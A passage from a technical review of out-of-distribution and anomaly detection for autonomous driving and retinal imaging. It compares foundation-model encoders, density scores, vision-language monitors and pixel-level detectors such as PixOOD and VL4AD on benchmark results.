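Smaller patches also seem to help with objects. On Lost and Found, DINO with a Gaussian mixture accepted 45% of images using 8 × 8 pixel patches and 55% using 16 × 16 pixel patches.

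### Foundation models against ordinary encoders

Keser and colleagues also tested the same network designs after ordinary training on ImageNet, and seven existing detectors on a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. A segmentation network assigns a class, such as road or car, to every pixel. The figures are again FPR95 in per cent.

| Encoder or detector | Real obstacles | Inserted objects | Heavy synthetic fog |
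|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 from ImageNet, Gaussian mixture | 62 | 75 | 28 |
| ResNet-50 from CLIP, Gaussian mixture | 36 | 66 | 47 |
| Swin-B from ImageNet, normalizing flow | 44 | 53 | 35 |
| Swin-B from Grounding DINO, normalizing flow | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Segmentation network, GradNorm | 43 | 94 | 6 |
| Segmentation network, nearest neighbours | 78 | 91 | 88 |
| Segmentation network, energy | 97 | 97 | 99 |

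Foundation-model pretraining improved detection of new objects with both Swin-B and ResNet-50. It also improved fog detection with Swin-B but worsened it with ResNet-50. GradNorm, which scores an image by the gradients it produces inside the segmentation network, nearly matched the best foundation-model monitor on fog but failed completely on inserted objects. A manufacturer that only wants to detect bad weather and can access the network's inner layers may therefore not need a foundation model.

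In Keser and colleagues' tests, Grounding DINO clearly outperformed the encoders that aren't foundation models, but not every foundation model did, so their conclusion that foundation models are clearly better is too broad. An ImageNet-trained vision transformer using the simple average similarity accepted 39% of the real-obstacle images as familiar, while the best of the 25 combinations with DINO accepted 45%. Autoencoders trained only on Cityscapes were much weaker, accepting at least 56%.

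Grounding DINO's advantage may come partly from its training on annotated objects, which requires features that preserve information about individual things in a scene. Keser and colleagues also joined features from its last three layers, a step they describe for no other model. Krumpl and colleagues got large gains on medical images by using several layers of an ordinary classifier, so the choice of layers could also explain part of Grounding DINO's advantage.

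The comparison may be unfair to DINOv2. It did very well on everyday photographs with a nearest-neighbour score, but Keser and colleagues applied nearest neighbours only to the segmentation network. They note that Cityscapes and ACDC were in DINOv2's pretraining data. Since their best results came from other models, they argue that this overlap can't explain the success of foundation models in general. The argument is sound, but the overlap makes DINOv2's results hard to interpret.

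### The density model matters as much as the encoder

Changing only the density model took Grounding DINO from nearly useless to nearly perfect on inserted objects. The table gives FPR95 in per cent for Grounding DINO's larger encoder and CLIP's largest ResNet.

| Score | Grounding DINO, inserted | Grounding DINO, real | CLIP, inserted | CLIP, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | 83 | 47 | 54 | 24 |
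| Similarity to the mean | 82 | 52 | 54 | 27 |
| One-class SVM | 85 | 54 | 54 | 24 |
| Gaussian mixture | 58 | 32 | 53 | 23 |
| Normalizing flow | 2 | 16 | 43 | 37 |

Grounding DINO's features evidently contained information about the inserted objects that the simpler scores didn't capture. Average similarity reached an AUROC of 60%, while the flow reached 99%. With CLIP, the choice of scoring method made much less difference, and the flow performed worst on real obstacles.

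More complicated density models can also make detection worse. With features from one of CLIP's mid-sized ResNets, average similarity accepted 7% of night images, while the flow accepted 34% and the Gaussian mixture 43%. Night scenes may lie far from the daytime images in nearly every direction. If so, average similarity is enough to detect them, and a more flexible model only adds errors.

This makes it hard to choose a monitor in advance. Keser and colleagues tuned the flow's settings on a held-out fifth of the reference data, without OOD images. But they couldn't tell from the reference data that Grounding DINO needs a flow while CLIP does well with a simple average. They learned this by testing 95 combinations on OOD images, and the best of 95 will do somewhat better on those images than on new ones. Still, Grounding DINO with a flow was at or near the top on most of the 12 sets, which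 is unlikely to be pure luck.

### Does the score predict perception errors?

A monitor is useful if the frames it flags are also the ones on which the car's perception fails. To test this, Keser and colleagues took three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes and ran them on the Indian images. They ranked the images by familiarity, using Grounding DINO with the flow, and measured segmentation quality on only the most familiar ones. They used mIoU, which divides the overlap between the predicted and true areas by their combined area for each class, then averages over the classes.

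| Indian images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.58 | 45.85 | 34.22 |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.73 | 46.81 | 35.40 |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.86 | 48.35 | 36.59 |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.38 | 50.52 | 38.36 |

Quality rose at every step for all three networks. This is good evidence that the novelty score contains information about perception errors, especially since the monitor never used the networks' outputs. Average accuracy per class rose less, by between 1 and 2.5 percentage points.

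The improvement is modest given that it required discarding three-quarters of the images. Keser and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes a perfect response to every flagged frame, as if a completely reliable driver took over each time. They also don't compare the filter with a simpler one, such as the segmentation network's own confidence, so the test doesn't show that the gain requires a foundation model.

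In a car, this filter would also flag too many images. The monitor had an FPR95 of 0% on Indian streets, so a threshold that accepts 95% of Cityscapes images would flag essentially all the Indian images, including the quarter that the networks handled best. The ranking within the Indian images is useful, but an engineer would have to set the threshold using images from India, or measure directly how perception errors grow with the novelty score, to take advantage of it.

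The test also involves a far shift, where the whole scene differs from the reference. It doesn't show whether the monitor would warn about a familiar German street where the network fails to detect a single crate.

### Speed

The best encoders were also the slowest. The table shows each encoder's speed on the A40, a data-centre graphics card, and its lowest FPR95 on real obstacles with any density model.

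| Encoder | Frames per second | Real obstacles accepted |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50 | 64 | 36% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 56 | 33% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 48 | 37% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 43 | 45% |
| DINOv2 ViT-G/14 | 35 | 30% |
| CLIP RN50x64 | 31 | 23% |
| Grounding DINO Swin-T | 27 | 16% |
| Grounding DINO Swin-B | 16 | 16% |

Swin-T, the smaller Grounding DINO encoder, looks like the better compromise for obstacles. It was more than 1.5 times as fast as Swin-B and equally good on real obstacles, though it missed 20% of the inserted objects, compared with 2% for Swin-B. Even Swin-B needs only about 60 milliseconds per frame, and a car at 50 km/h travels less than a metre in that time. However, a car's computer is likely to be slower than an A40 and also has to run the perception system.

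The timings probably include a fixed amount of time for steps such as loading the images. CLIP's ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 ran at almost the same speed even though ResNet-101 is about twice as deep, and the smallest DINOv2 was slower than the next size up. The faster encoders may therefore differ in speed by more than the table shows.

### Sentences written by the driver

Keser and colleagues used only image features, even from the models that can also process text. Mao, Jhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Enhanced Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Driving*, used text to let drivers decide what counts as normal. A driver might write that the car should expect a clear, bright and open road, or describe conditions that would be abnormal. The method then works as follows:

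1. Encode the sentences and the camera image with CLIP.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the image and each sentence. With ten sentences, this gives a vector of ten numbers, which serves as the image's features.
3. Average these vectors over one half of the reference images.
4. Measure how far the other half lie from that average, and set a threshold that most of them pass.

Unlike the largest similarity or MCM, this score can reflect an unusual pattern across all the sentences. Each feature has a meaning the driver can check. Because the sentences can mention light or weather, the method can also respond to fog, unlike one that uses only class names.

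Mao and colleagues tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a town at noon in clear weather as the reference. All ten shifts were changes in appearance, such as snow, night or a blurred camera. They report F1. Because half the test images were OOD, a detector that flags every image would score 66.7%, with 100% recall and 50% precision.

| Features | Average over ten shifts | Fog | Rain | Night |
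|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every image | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| ResNet-50 from ImageNet | 81.9 | 82.0 | 66.6 | 95.6 |
| Vision transformer from ImageNet | 73.4 | 75.7 | 70.1 | 67.6 |
| Sentences about normal conditions | 73.8 | 66.2 | 64.0 | 87.8 |
| Sentences about abnormal conditions | 76.9 | 79.3 | 63.1 | 92.5 |
| Longer set about abnormal conditions | 83.6 | 69.2 | 67.1 | 94.4 |

The best of 24 language-based variants scored less than two points higher than the ordinary ResNet. On fog and rain, it did barely better than a detector that flags everything. SelfOracle, an older detector that uses reconstruction error, reached 88% on rain without using any text.

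Mao and colleagues didn't test CLIP's image features alone, so their results can't show whether the sentences helped or CLIP is simply a better encoder than the vision transformer. Sentences about abnormal conditions also give the detector information about the anomalies it is meant to find, much as adding "glaucoma" to the class names did in the eye clinic. Letting people define normal conditions in words is attractive, but these experiments don't show that it detects more than image features do.

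### Asking a model whether a scene is unusual

Recent work has moved from CLIP-style models to generative vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in text. They may be able to detect scenes in which every object is familiar but the combination is wrong. Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, give the examples of traffic lights carried on a lorry and a stop sign printed on a billboard. Such scenes would hardly change an average of image features, since streets often contain both lorries and traffic lights.

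Brusnicki and colleagues first showed 33 models 100 real traffic images, half of them anomalous, and asked whether each scene was anomalous. GPT-5 found 77% of the anomalies but took 29 seconds per image, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel about 400 metres. Gemini 2.0 Flash took under three seconds but found only 62%. These results show that a yes-or-no question alone worked poorly in 2025, though newer models may well do better.

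A more structured procedure, called SAVANT, raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's recall from 62% to 90%. The model describes the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects and the environment separately, and then judges the image together with its four descriptions. Optimised prompts brought the model's accuracy to 88%, but each image then took 18 seconds.

To make the method fast enough for a car, Brusnicki and colleagues fine-tuned a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL with seven billion parameters, on labelled images. Fine-tuning raised its recall from 48% to 91%, and it took 0.08 seconds per image. Its precision of 97% implies that it flagged about 3% of the normal images.

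These figures look better than Grounding DINO's 16% miss rate for obstacles, but the tasks differ. The fine-tuned model learned from thousands of images with labelled anomalies, and the test images came from the same collection. It resembles RF-Deep, the lung-scan detector trained with OOD examples, more than a monitor trained only on normal streets. Gemini drafted the labels, and people reviewed and corrected them, so some of Gemini's mistakes may remain in the test set. Fog and unusual lighting were still the hardest anomalies for the model.

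#### Checking for listed conditions

Another option is to check whether the car is in conditions it was designed for, including road types, markings and weather. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested whether general models could recognise 232 such conditions from written definitions, with ten images of each.

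GPT-4o recognised 40% when it received all the conditions in one list, and 73% when it received separate prompts for five areas of expertise and instructions to reason step by step. The best model for weather, Llama 4 Maverick, recognised 77% of the weather images. Ünal and colleagues chose images that clearly show each condition, so performance on ordinary camera frames could be worse. They consider the method too unreliable to use alone in a car but good enough for checking routes in advance, when a person can correct the errors.

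#### Features instead of answers

A generative model's internal features can identify unsafe driving plans better than its direct answers. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) trained a safety score for a car's planned path on frozen features from two such models, Qwen and Cosmos. It used labelled examples to set thresholds that should catch about 90% of unsafe cases. In new scenarios in the CARLA simulator, the monitor caught 89.6% of unsafe cases with Qwen's features and 88.4% with Cosmos's. The models' direct answers caught only about 5% for Qwen and 39% for Cosmos.

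The 90% target isn't guaranteed in practice, because the calibration assumes that its examples are interchangeable with the frames the monitor will later receive. But successive frames from one drive are strongly related, and the new scenarios differ from the calibration data.

This work includes no comparable test of DINOv3 as a monitor of whole scenes. *The Constant Eye* used DINOv3 for planning, and *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) used it to find unfamiliar pixels.

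#### Unusual scenes and unsafe actions

Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, question whether a monitor should look for unusual scenes at all. A car may respond to a very strange scene correctly, with no need for intervention, or dangerously. Their monitor therefore evaluates the car's behaviour. A vision-language model is given the video up to 2.5 seconds before the outcome and predicts what the car should do. The monitor then compares this prediction with what the car did.

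On 235 generated video clips, the two-stage monitor was right 83.0% of the time, compared with 74.5% for a model that judged the video in one step. The two-stage monitor caught more of the inappropriate actions (77% vs. 54%) but also wrongly flagged more of the appropriate ones (12% vs. 7%).

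## Can the same features locate an unknown object on the road?

The same features can locate an unknown object if it takes up enough of the image. Detectors that score small regions of a frame can outline an unfamiliar object without training on any, though they are weakest on small, distant obstacles. The best ones perform almost as well as detectors trained with artificial anomalies.

### From one vector to a map of scores

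A vision transformer produces a vector for each image patch. The whole-frame monitors that Keser and colleagues tested reduce these vectors to one per frame, which can hide a small object. DINOv2 uses patches of 14 × 14 pixels, so a frame of 2048 × 1024 pixels holds 146 × 73 = 10,658 whole patches. Suppose a crate half a metre wide and tall lies 50 metres ahead of a camera with a focal length of 2,200 pixels. It appears 0.5 × 2,200 / 50 = 22 pixels across and covers 484 pixels, or about 2.5 patches. If the frame's vector were a plain average of the patch vectors, the crate would contribute about one part in 4,300. At 100 metres, it would cover only about 60% of a single patch.

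A patch-level detector avoids the averaging by scoring each patch vector separately. It then enlarges the grid of scores to the size of the frame, so that every pixel has a score.

Road benchmarks usually report two figures for such a map. Average precision (AP) is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, averaged over all levels of recall. FPR95 is the share of normal pixels flagged when the detector catches 95% of the anomalous ones. Even when FPR95 is low, most of the flagged pixels can be normal. For example, a detector that catches 95% of the crate's 484 pixels and flags 1% of the other pixels in the frame marks about 460 pixels correctly and 21,000 wrongly, a precision of 2%. Each cell in the tables below gives AP and then FPR95, both in per cent.

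### PixOOD: class scores and distances

Vojíř, Šochman and Matas (2024), in *PixOOD*, built a detector on frozen DINOv2 patch features. It needs Cityscapes images with a class label for every pixel, but no examples of anomalies. It works as follows:

1. Train a small network to classify the patches into the 19 Cityscapes classes, such as road, car and vegetation.
2. Summarise the training patches of each class by up to 1,000 representative vectors.
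3. For a new patch, record two numbers for each class: the network's score for that class, and the distance to the class's nearest representative.
4. Compare how likely this pair of numbers is under a Gaussian fitted to normal patches and under a very broad Gaussian that stands for everything else. The ratio of the two likelihoods is r.
5. Convert the ratio into a novelty score, S = 1 − F(r), where F(r) is the share of normal training patches with a ratio of r or lower.

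After the last step, a score of 0.99 means that only 1% of the normal patches were at least as unusual as the patch being scored.

Step 2 has to represent a class such as "car", whose wheels and windscreens look nothing alike. It places the representatives cₖ by minimising

L = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ w(k,i) × [d(xᵢ, cₖ)/βₖ + log βₖ]

Here xᵢ is a training patch and d is distance. The weight w(k,i) spreads each patch over several representatives early in training and later concentrates on the nearest one. The scale βₖ lets a representative cover a wider area where patches are sparse, and the logarithm keeps βₖ from growing without limit. Training also relocates representatives that attract too few patches. Common kinds of patch end up with many representatives nearby, so a short distance indicates a dense part of feature space.

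In a longer version of *PixOOD*, Vojíř, Šochman and Matas (2025) tested the method's parts separately on three sets of road images. Average AP was 74% with the classifier's confidence alone, 81% with distance alone, and 95% with both. Using one mean per class instead of 1,000 representatives lowered the full method's average AP to 88%.

The longer paper also adds a unified version, which uses the highest class score and the shortest distance over all classes. The original version can instead treat only road and pavement as normal. The choice matters a great deal, as results on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, a benchmark of small road obstacles, show:

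| Version of PixOOD | Scored on the road only | Scored on the whole image |
|---|---|---|
| Road and pavement are normal | 93.6 / 0.5 | 9.6 / 59.4 |
| Unified, all classes are normal | 81.2 / 2.8 | 69.4 / 4.8 |

The first version works best on the road, but it flags an ordinary house as an anomaly. A car could use it only with a separate system that reliably marks the road, including the part hidden by the crate.

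*Towards Real-Time PixOOD* found an even steeper fall on the original Lost and Found images, from 87% AP on the road to 0.2% on the full frame, because of false alarms outside the road. The unified version's 69% suggests that such a fall is avoidable, although the two benchmarks use different images and labels.

### Detectors with little or no training

PROWL needs far fewer labels than PixOOD. Sinhamahapatra, Schwaiger and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Dino*, took a handful of labelled examples of each Cityscapes class and averaged DINOv2's patch features over each example. These averages are the prototypes. For every location in a new image, PROWL finds the highest cosine similarity v to any prototype and computes

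w = 1 − (v − v_min)/(v_max − v_min)

It flags locations where w exceeds a threshold, 0.55 by default. Five examples per class already worked well, and more than 15 added little.

If v_min and v_max in the formula come from the same image, as they appear to, the least familiar location always gets a score of 1, so PROWL flags something even on an empty, ordinary street. A second step limits these false alarms. CutLER, a network trained on unlabelled ImageNet pictures to find objects of any kind, draws masks around the objects in the scene. PROWL then marks a whole mask as unknown if most of its pixels have high scores, and ignores flagged pixels outside the masks.

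| Test images | PROWL alone | PROWL with CutLER |
|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | 46.0 / 26.6 | 75.3 / 1.8 |
| Fishyscapes Static (objects pasted into Cityscapes) | 61.1 / 20.3 | 70.3 / 8.2 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | 11.1 / 47.0 | 73.5 / 5.6 |

The masks made the largest difference on the obstacle track, where the objects are small. This suggests that DINOv2's similarities were often high in the right place but also in many wrong ones. These figures are uncertain, because the anomaly track has only ten images with public labels and the hidden test set could give different results. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues also measured false alarms "at the best TPR (or 95%)", where TPR is the share of anomalous pixels caught. If the masks never covered 95% of those pixels, the false-alarm figure was measured at a lower TPR than in other papers, which makes a low figure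 easier to reach.

Nayal, Salloum and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models*, tried an even simpler method with InternImage, a large convolutional network already fine-tuned to segment street scenes. They discuss DINOv2 and CLIP but tested only two sizes of InternImage. The method uses k-means to divide each image's features into five clusters. It labels a whole cluster unknown if the segmentation network's highest class score is below 1.5 for more than 30% of the cluster's pixels.

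On RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 images with unusual objects, the larger model reached an AP of 50% and flagged 62% of normal pixels, while the smaller one reached 37% and flagged 70%. Pretrained features can support much better detection, since the same comparison lists an AP of 86% for the dense nearest-neighbour method from *Far Away in the Deep Space*. Clustering is probably part of the problem, because a crate the size of two or three patches is unlikely to get its own cluster when there are only five and the street already contains road, buildings, sky and vegetation. This fits the report by Nayal and colleagues that detection was most consistent for larger objects.

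### What class names contribute

VL4AD brings text into the pixel map. Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2024), in *VL4AD*, combined a frozen CLIP-type image encoder with a decoder that proposes 250 masks per image. They trained the decoder on ordinary labelled images, including Cityscapes. For each mask i, the model computes a softmax probability cᵢₖ for each known class name k, as MCM does for a whole image. The novelty score of a pixel is then

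S = −maxₖ Σᵢ sᵢ × cᵢₖ

where sᵢ is the degree to which mask i covers the pixel.

Two changes to the class names helped. VL4AD gives each class several synonyms, such as "tree" and "bushes" for vegetation, and uses the best match. It also merges the 19 classes into three groups: people, moving objects and background. Where road meets pavement, the softmax splits its weight between two known classes, which makes the boundary look unfamiliar. Merging the classes removes this false alarm, and it cut the share of normal pixels flagged from 14% to 6% on RoadAnomaly and from 10% to 4% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found.

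Even so, a new object can resemble a known class. On the anomaly track, VL4AD mistook caravans for trucks. These mistakes affected about 10% of the predictions, which was enough that the detector had to flag 82% of normal pixels to catch 95% of anomalous ones. Zhong and colleagues then used the negative-label method described earlier, adding names of unfamiliar objects, including "caravan", to the softmax without counting them as known classes. This reduced the share of normal pixels flagged to 3%.

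They took the extra names from the file names of the test images, so this is a best case. A more informative experiment added one name at a time and separated the RoadAnomaly images that contain the named object from those that don't:

| Added name | Images with the object: before → after | Other images: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Tyre | 7.4 / 67.2 → 18.0 / 3.8 | 90.7 / 5.2 → 91.2 / 5.2 |
| Cardboard | 82.7 / 10.8 → 89.0 / 3.0 | 89.6 / 5.2 → 89.9 / 5.2 |
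| Cone | 62.6 / 9.1 → 69.1 / 5.6 | 90.2 / 5.2 → 90.7 / 5.9 |
| Animal | 94.8 / 3.6 → 97.1 / 3.1 | 72.7 / 7.9 → 71.5 / 7.6 |

Listing an object's name helps VL4AD detect that object but does almost nothing for others. VL4AD has to detect unlisted objects by how poorly they match the known classes.

That often works. Without any extra names, its AP on RoadAnomaly was 89%. The encoder's pretraining seems to help. In a comparison without synonyms or merged classes, replacing the encoder with a frozen one pretrained on ImageNet lowered AP from 72% to 63%, and from 71% to 42% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found. But the CLIP-type encoder was trained on two billion captioned images, so the difference may come from the amount of data rather than the captions.

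The wording of the known classes also affects the results. Zhong and colleagues found that a generic description of "rider" partly matched the animals in RoadAnomaly, so they replaced it with narrower terms such as "motorcyclist". The change was sensible, but it relied on knowledge of the test set.

### Against detectors trained on artificial outliers

Many of the strongest road detectors learn from artificial outliers, usually objects taken from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. RbA ("rejected by all") learns to give these objects low scores for every known class, and UNO adds an extra class for them. The figures for PixOOD, RbA and UNO come from Vojíř and colleagues, and those for VL4AD from Zhong and colleagues. All the figures cover the whole image, except those for the obstacle track, which cover only the road.

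| Method | Outliers used in training | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes Lost and Found | Anomaly track | Obstacle track |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD, unified | None | 84.1 / 10.9 | 69.4 / 4.8 | 86.0 / 25.0 | 82.6 / 0.5 |
| PixOOD, road and pavement | None | – | – | – | 88.9 / 0.3 |
| VL4AD | None | 88.9 / 6.4 | 73.7 / 3.9 | 82.5 / 82.4 | 76.4 / 0.6 |
| VL4AD with extra names | None, but names of test objects | 92.2 / 5.8 | 73.8 / 4.6 | 92.9 / 3.3 | 78.7 / 0.6 |
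| UNO | Synthetic only | 82.4 / 9.2 | 74.8 / 6.8 | 96.1 / 2.3 | 89.0 / 0.6 |
| UNO | Real objects | 88.5 / 7.4 | 81.9 / 1.3 | 96.3 / 2.0 | 93.2 / 0.2 |
| RbA | Real objects | 85.4 / 6.9 | 66.2 / 6.1 | 94.5 / 4.6 | 95.1 / 0.1 |

Training with outliers clearly helps on both tracks of SegmentMeIfYouCan. On RoadAnomaly, VL4AD matched UNO without any outliers, so the advantage isn't universal.

The answer also depends on the road. Vojíř and colleagues report results on ISSU, a benchmark of anomalies on Indian roads, for detectors trained either there or on Cityscapes. RbA with outliers had an AP of 96% on the road when trained on Indian images. With Cityscapes training, its AP fell to 76% and it flagged 69% of normal pixels. The AP of PixOOD's road-and-pavement version fell only from 93% to 92%, and it flagged about 5% of normal pixels after Cityscapes training. A whole-frame monitor would flag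 nearly all of these Indian streets, whereas PixOOD can still distinguish the object from the road. On the full image, however, PixOOD's unified version flagged unfamiliar buildings and traffic beside the road, and its AP after Cityscapes training was only 27%, compared with 56% for RbA.

Recent methods have combined the two approaches. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) introduces VL-Anomaly, which adds text alignment to an existing detector, Mask2Anomaly, and raises AP on Fishyscapes Lost and Found from 46% to 70%. Vojíř and colleagues list 71% for Mask2Anomaly trained with outliers, so text alignment may substitute for outlier training without improving on it. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a method that uses CLIP to filter candidate objects and needs no additional training.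 When given names of unfamiliar objects, it reached 75% on the same benchmark, below UNO's 82%.

### Does DINOv3 help?

DINOv3's designers took particular care to preserve patch features, so it should suit this task, but the first comparison with DINOv2 is mixed. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* ran PixOOD with small versions of both encoders. On Lost and Found, scored only within the road area, DINOv2 reached an AP of 87% and flagged 2% of normal pixels, while DINOv3 reached 79% and flagged 15%. The paper suggests that DINOv3's larger patches, 16 pixels wide instead of 14, are the likely cause.

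Its own results on railway scenes with artificial obstacles suggest that patch size isn't the whole explanation:

| Longest side of the image | DINOv2: patches across | DINOv2: AP | DINOv3: patches across | DINOv3: AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,792 pixels | 128 | 43.6% | 112 | 56.8% |
| 896 pixels | 64 | 46.8% | 56 | 24.9% |
| 640 pixels | 45 | 39.5% | 40 | 10.6% |

DINOv2 with 45 patches across the image did better than DINOv3 with 56, even though DINOv2's input image was smaller. DINOv3's features evidently degrade more when the image shrinks, and not only because there are fewer patches. At the highest resolution, DINOv3 was clearly better.

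The choice of layer could matter as much as the choice of encoder. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared several of the 24 layers of a DINOv2 model and got the best results from layers 16 and 21. The early layers and the last layer, which many detectors use by default, were less informative.

Resolution also limits how fast these detectors can run. The original PixOOD takes up to 4.7 seconds to process a frame of about 2000 × 1000 pixels on an A100 graphics card. The faster version processes 75 frames per second on a computer designed for vehicles, but those frames are 640 pixels wide. The AP of 87% on Lost and Found comes from full-size frames. At a width of 640 pixels, the crate 50 metres away is only 7 pixels across, about a quarter of one patch.

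### The errors that remain

The most serious weakness is detecting distant objects. VL4AD's AP on the obstacle track was 17 points below UNO's, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to CLIP's training on pictures with a large central object. When they cropped the area around an obstacle and ran the model on the crop alone, the obstacle stood out much more clearly from the road. This isn't yet a solution, because they had to know where the obstacle was to crop the image, but running the model on an enlarged view of the distant road might help.

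AP understates the problem because it counts pixels. The example crate covers about 12,100 pixels at 10 metres and 121 at 100 metres, so the near crate counts a hundred times as much. SegmentMeIfYouCan therefore also reports an F1 score for whole objects, which penalises missed objects and false detections regardless of their size. On the obstacle track, PixOOD's road-and-pavement version was only four points behind UNO in AP but 27 points behind in F1 (51% against 78%). VL4AD's F1 was 24%. PixOOD scores patches without modelling an object's shape, which leads to holes in large objects and scattered false alarms in cluttered scenes. Detectors that work with whole masks can instead miss an object entirely, as some did with thin objects on Indian roads.

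Unusual views of familiar things also cause false alarms. PixOOD flagged mountains, forests and a convertible's roof because nothing like them appears in Cityscapes. Vojíř and colleagues note that some users might want such warnings, but a driver would not want them to make the car brake unnecessarily.

Road markings and shadows are harder to rule out by appearance alone, since both can have sharp outlines and differ in colour from the surrounding road. Depth might help, because they are flat and a crate is not. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) uses SAM 2, a general segmentation model that accepts points or boxes as prompts, to find the road and derive novelty scores, and Depth Anything V2 to estimate depth from a single image. Depth estimates will probably help least with the distant crate, which rises only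 a few pixels above the road.

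## When a near shift is missed, is the signal absent from the features or lost in the scoring?

Both happen, but the features often contain signal that the usual scores miss. Scores based on class names miss much of the signal when an image's appearance changes, and averaging over the whole image dilutes the signal from small lesions. The signal for glaucoma is the most likely to be largely missing from the features, though the evidence is incomplete.

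Suppose a detector misses glaucoma. If the encoder has discarded whatever distinguishes eyes with glaucoma from the reference eyes, the features of both groups have the same distribution, and every score computed from them has an AUROC of 50%. If some difference remains in the features, a better score can detect it with the same frozen encoder.

If any score detects the shift, that proves the signal is present in the features. An AUROC far below 50% also proves this, because reversing the score would put it above 50%. A failed score shows only that this particular score doesn't work. Absence is harder to establish, and the usual evidence is that even a classifier trained on labelled examples of the shift fails. If such a classifier succeeds, a detector may still fail, because it has no examples to show which differences matter.

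In driving images, there is a clear case where the signal was in the features but lost in the scoring. Keser and colleagues raised Grounding DINO's AUROC on inserted objects from 60% to 99% by changing only the density model. The medical evidence is more mixed.

### Adding image distances to class names

Das and colleagues looked for unused signal in FLAIR, the retinal vision-language model that did so poorly with MCM in Ju and colleagues' benchmark. They noticed that ultra-wide-field images got nearly the same MCM scores as ordinary retinal photographs but lay elsewhere in feature space. Their method, PROTON, therefore adds a distance between images. It needs no reference set, because it builds one from the images that arrive at the clinic. For each new image, it takes these steps:

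1. Compute MCM from the class names as usual.
2. Compare the image's vector v with a prototype μ_c for each class, and compute S_proto = 1 − max over c of cos(v, μ_c).
3. Combine the two scores: S = α × (−MCM) + (1 − α) × S_proto.
4. If MCM is at least 0.7, store v under the best-matching class. The prototype is the average of the last 100 vectors stored for that class, scaled to unit length.

PROTON uses MCM alone until every class has five stored images. Step 4 also requires a low temperature, because two-class MCM scores never reach 0.7 at τ = 1.

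The weight α depends on s², the variance of all MCM scores so far:

α = 0.7 − 0.4 × sigmoid(100 × (s² − 0.02))

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. PROTON is meant to rely more on the prototypes when the MCM scores become more erratic, as they are expected to do on unfamiliar images. With two classes, MCM lies between 0.5 and 1, so its variance can't exceed 0.0625 and α stays between 0.31 and 0.65, which means both scores always contribute.

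The table adds PROTON's parts one at a time. The last two rows use labelled ID images, which PROTON doesn't have. All figures are AUROCs in per cent.

| Score on FLAIR's features | New diseases | Ultra-wide-field | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 53.9 | 42.4 | 76.4 |
| With prototypes, equal weights | 59.2 | 57.9 | 80.9 |
| With adaptive weights | 61.4 | 62.7 | 82.9 |
| With the 0.7 threshold (full PROTON) | 62.7 | 66.3 | 84.5 |
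| Nearest neighbours, labelled images | – | 70.8 | – |
| Mahalanobis, labelled images | – | 68.6 | – |

For ultra-wide-field images, much of the signal was lost in the scoring. The prototypes alone added 15 points. The hierarchical prompts described earlier reach 88% with the same frozen encoder, so even the distances to labelled images left a good deal of the signal unused.

On new diseases, PROTON gained only nine points and still accepted 79% of the glaucoma and macular degeneration images. One average per class may be too crude to capture such small differences, or the features may contain little about these diseases. The nearest-neighbour result for new diseases would help decide between these explanations, but Das and colleagues report it only for ultra-wide-field images. Ju and colleagues reached 74% with learned prompts and both encoders frozen, so FLAIR's features do contain more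 information than PROTON used.

PROTON also has a weakness that matters most for near shifts. It uses MCM, the score that originally failed, to choose which images to trust. If FLAIR classifies a glaucoma image as healthy with high confidence, PROTON adds that image to the healthy prototype, which makes later glaucoma images look more familiar. When the share of ID images in the stream fell from 70% to 30%, the AUROC on new diseases dropped from 63% to 59%. Most clinics see mainly familiar conditions, so this is a moderate problem.

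### Signal in earlier layers

Most detectors use only the encoder's last layer, which could have dropped details that earlier layers still represent. Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (*Mysteries of the Deep*, 2025) tested this on everyday photographs, mainly with CLIP. They passed each layer's features through the projection that CLIP normally applies only at the end, computed an MCM score for each layer, and averaged the scores of up to five layers, always including the last.

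They chose the layers without any OOD images. For each combination, they scored a set of unlabelled ID images, sorted the scores into a histogram, and computed its entropy:

H = −Σ p_b log p_b

Here p_b is the share of images in bin b. They kept the combination with the lowest entropy, in which ID images get similar scores, expecting OOD images to then stand out. But low entropy doesn't guarantee this, because a combination that gave every image the same score, ID or OOD, would have the lowest entropy of all.

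With ImageNet as the ID set, combining layers raised the average AUROC on two near-OOD sets from 68% to 76%. FPR95 fell from 85% to 75%, so the detector still accepted three out of four unfamiliar images. Earlier layers evidently contain some useful signal, but on their own they rarely beat the last layer. The entropy rule contributed little to the average gain, because randomly chosen layers did about as well, though much less consistently. The gains also depended on the encoder. A larger CLIP model barely improved on far shifts, and DINOv2 improved less reliably than most CLIP models.

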